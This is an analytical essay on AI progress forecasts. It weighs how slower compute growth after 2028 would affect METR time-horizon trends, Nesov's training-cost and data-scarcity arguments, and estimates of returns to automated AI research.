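Slower compute growth therefore slows AI progress in two ways. Training runs grow more slowly, and researchers find better methods more slowly because they can run fewer experiments. The first row of the table uses roughly the paper's estimates, with γ at 0.454 and efficiency rising 3.5-fold a year. The other rows follow from the formula.

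| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in horizon | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 29 months |

The first row matches METR's trend because Whitfill and colleagues worked backward from that trend to get the 3.5-fold figure. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. In this model, methods would still improve if compute stopped growing, but more and more slowly.

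Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in one family use nearly the same methods, so compute accounts for most of the difference between them. On logarithmic axes, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. Adjusting for the balance of model size and text raised this to 95%. But the lines flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

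The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows around 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 21 months afterward. Each doubling after 2028 then adds 14 months of delay, so a milestone two doublings later comes 28 months late and one six doublings later comes seven years late. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

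Leaving out human researchers changes the result little. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues include OpenAI's staff, which had grown 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than human staff, and Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that this kind of runaway progress won't happen.

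### The faster doubling of 2026

A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old trend. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

So the premise that the horizon grows at a constant rate has failed. There were already signs of this when the slowdown paper came out. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

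The proportional link between horizon and compute is also in doubt. For the model to fit a 3.6-month doubling, research compute would have to grow about 15-fold a year instead of fourfold. In 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Allowing for better chips, their computing power was growing only about 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year, respectively. A laboratory could move compute from customers to research, but probably not fast enough to close that gap.

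Errors in measurement don't seem to explain the faster trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. The evidence is also weaker for long tasks, because in January 2026 METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

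*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but they do get harder beyond that. A tenfold increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this effect may have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the acceleration since then.

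That leaves two main explanations. One is reinforcement learning, which laboratories could scale up very quickly only while it used a small share of their compute. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the year, predicted for this reason that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but it had not done so by November. If this explanation is right, progress will again depend closely on compute. The other explanation is that AI systems now do enough research to speed up the search for better methods, which would make progress less dependent on compute.

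The time horizon must double about 2.6 times to grow from 27 hours to a working month, which would take until about September 2027 at the current pace. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would be too late to delay that milestone, but it could still delay horizons of a year or more.

Practical milestones may be much further off than METR's tasks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and almost six years if it doubles every 14. Naam also finds the gap is growing. Because ordinary work has more doublings left, slower compute growth would matter more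 for it than for benchmarks.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) starts from the cost of training systems, the clusters of chips that train a single model. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 chips in 2022. Nesov expected a site in Abilene, Texas, to hold 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That would be about 160 times as much computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold growth a year. But the computing power a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold a year, so the rest of the growth has to come from bigger budgets.

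| Year of training system | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov considered the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 one out of reach, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold would take another 22 years, until about 2050. At that rate, the horizon would double only every 29 months under the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

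Nesov also expected each unit of compute to help less, because text would run out. Networks that activate only some of their parameters for each token save compute but need more text. A very sparse one might do best with 240 tokens per active parameter, 12 times the Chinchilla rule of thumb. By the 6ND formula, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers had recently disclosed datasets of 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating text about five times works nearly as well as having five times as much new text, and repeating it up to 15 times still helps somewhat, but using 40 trillion tokens 15 times would supply only 600 trillion.

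Finally, Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning would make up the difference. In one study, models tried each problem many times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. If so, pretraining would limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

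The arithmetic about chip prices still holds. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes 19 years instead of 22. One commenter replied that chipmakers would have to give up some of their large profit margins if budgets stopped growing. Nesov answered that lower margins could save at most 2.8 years, and only once.

The date of the funding limit looks too early. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion by August 2026. Chip analyst Dylan Patel and the host of the podcast episode *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026) discussed more than $10 trillion of AI capital spending by the end of the decade, and a $770 billion system would be less than 8% of that. Budgets still can't double every year for long, so the limit will probably still arrive, but later. However, companies don't necessarily put all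 their chips into one model. Nesov calculated that the Abilene site could support a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, but the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than a quarter of that.

The shortage of natural text also remains a problem, although better filtering and synthetic data have eased it. The doubts about reinforcement learning now look weakest. OpenAI's reasoning models improved greatly with almost no change in pretraining loss, and by autumn 2026 an AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A model without this training seems very unlikely to have found the proof in 400 tries. Nobody has published that comparison, but the slowdown argument requires only that reinforcement learning can turn compute into new results.

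Another commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use the chips they already have. Whitfill and colleagues' formula doesn't include this delay.

### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

The opposite view is that AI progress could speed up even if compute stopped growing. Once AI systems can do AI research, the better methods they find make them better at research, so they can find still more improvements on the same chips. Researchers call the extreme version a software intelligence explosion.

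Whether the loop speeds up depends on how fast good ideas run out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a number, r, the returns to software research. People commonly estimate it from past data:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, every doubling of the total research done so far brings two doublings of efficiency. The critical value of r is 1. To see why, suppose AI does all the research and works twice as fast each time efficiency doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but the same amount of time. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research as the last, so it takes less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

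| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Fixed compute could slow the loop, because research needs experiments and experiments need compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which plays the role of r when labor and compute grow together. If only labor grows, this figure is multiplied by labor's weight in the same estimate, 0.67. The result is about 0.64, and the loop slows down. These are rough estimates from one company, and the calculation ignores that more efficient methods let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

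Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labor can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. It concludes that there is a good chance compute bottlenecks wouldn't slow an explosion until its late stages.

### How scale-dependent innovations inflate r

Even the past data used to estimate r may be misleading, because companies kept buying chips while they improved their methods. If an innovation works better at larger scale, growth in compute makes it look like a bigger discovery than it was. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A new network design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in small training runs but by a factor of 4 in runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers discover it while runs are small, the company scales up a thousandfold, and someone records a fourfold gain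 in efficiency. With fixed hardware, the gain would have been little more than 1.1-fold. On a logarithmic scale, over nine tenths of the recorded gain came from the added compute.

Davidson argues that the real bias is much smaller, because companies probably compare each new method with one from a few months or a year earlier, and compute doesn't grow a thousandfold in a year. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company triples the size of its training run in a year and measures a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency, which would have been 2.5-fold at the old size. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 76% of the larger one, so r should be about a quarter lower.

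Lowering r by about a quarter matters little if r is far above 1. A measured value of 1.5 would fall to 1.14 and the loop would still speed up, but a value of 1.2 would fall to 0.91 and the loop would slow down. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure efficiency. Epoch AI adds that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting those would bring r back up.

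Adjusting r doesn't account for every effect of scale. Some innovations might be impossible to discover without larger training runs, because they do nothing at smaller scales. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek-V3's most valuable innovations work best at scale, even though people often cite the model as proof that clever methods can replace chips.

The best recent evidence on fixed hardware comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the pace of progress roughly doubled without a similar speedup in the growth of training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labor barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. The result doesn't test the more moderate view that compute would cap the speedup at several times today's pace. Anthropic's compute was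 also still growing during this period, and its experimental compute may have grown faster than before. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson still finds compute bottlenecks very plausible and thinks the outcome could go either way.

### Erdil's and Patel's forecasts

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. The two disagree mainly about what AI researchers could do with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of natural data. For an explosion, those researchers would have to improve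 the efficiency of their methods by many orders of magnitude before the gains ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect that.

In November, by contrast, Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year superintelligence seemed at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI systems solved famous math problems by combining known ideas with enormous persistence, and he thinks AI research rewards the same skills. As an example, he cites an AI researcher's view that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already available.

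The comparison with mathematics depends on how much compute AI systems need to check their ideas. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) points out that loss on unseen text is a very clear measure of success. But measuring a new method's loss requires a training run, while a computer can check a proof without one. Patel and Han's study of what drives pretraining progress cost up to about $100,000 in chip time, even though it used very small models. When Sutskever said in 2025 that important ideas need little hardware, Patel objected that researchers had to show that the Transformer worked at larger and larger scales.

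Automated AI researchers also need chips to run. Patel reports that over the summer of 2026, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide them between running AI researchers and running those researchers' experiments.

Most of what Patel forecast would happen before the slowdown that Nesov expected. Erdil's median date is about 12 years after 2028, and slower compute growth could delay progress during those years.
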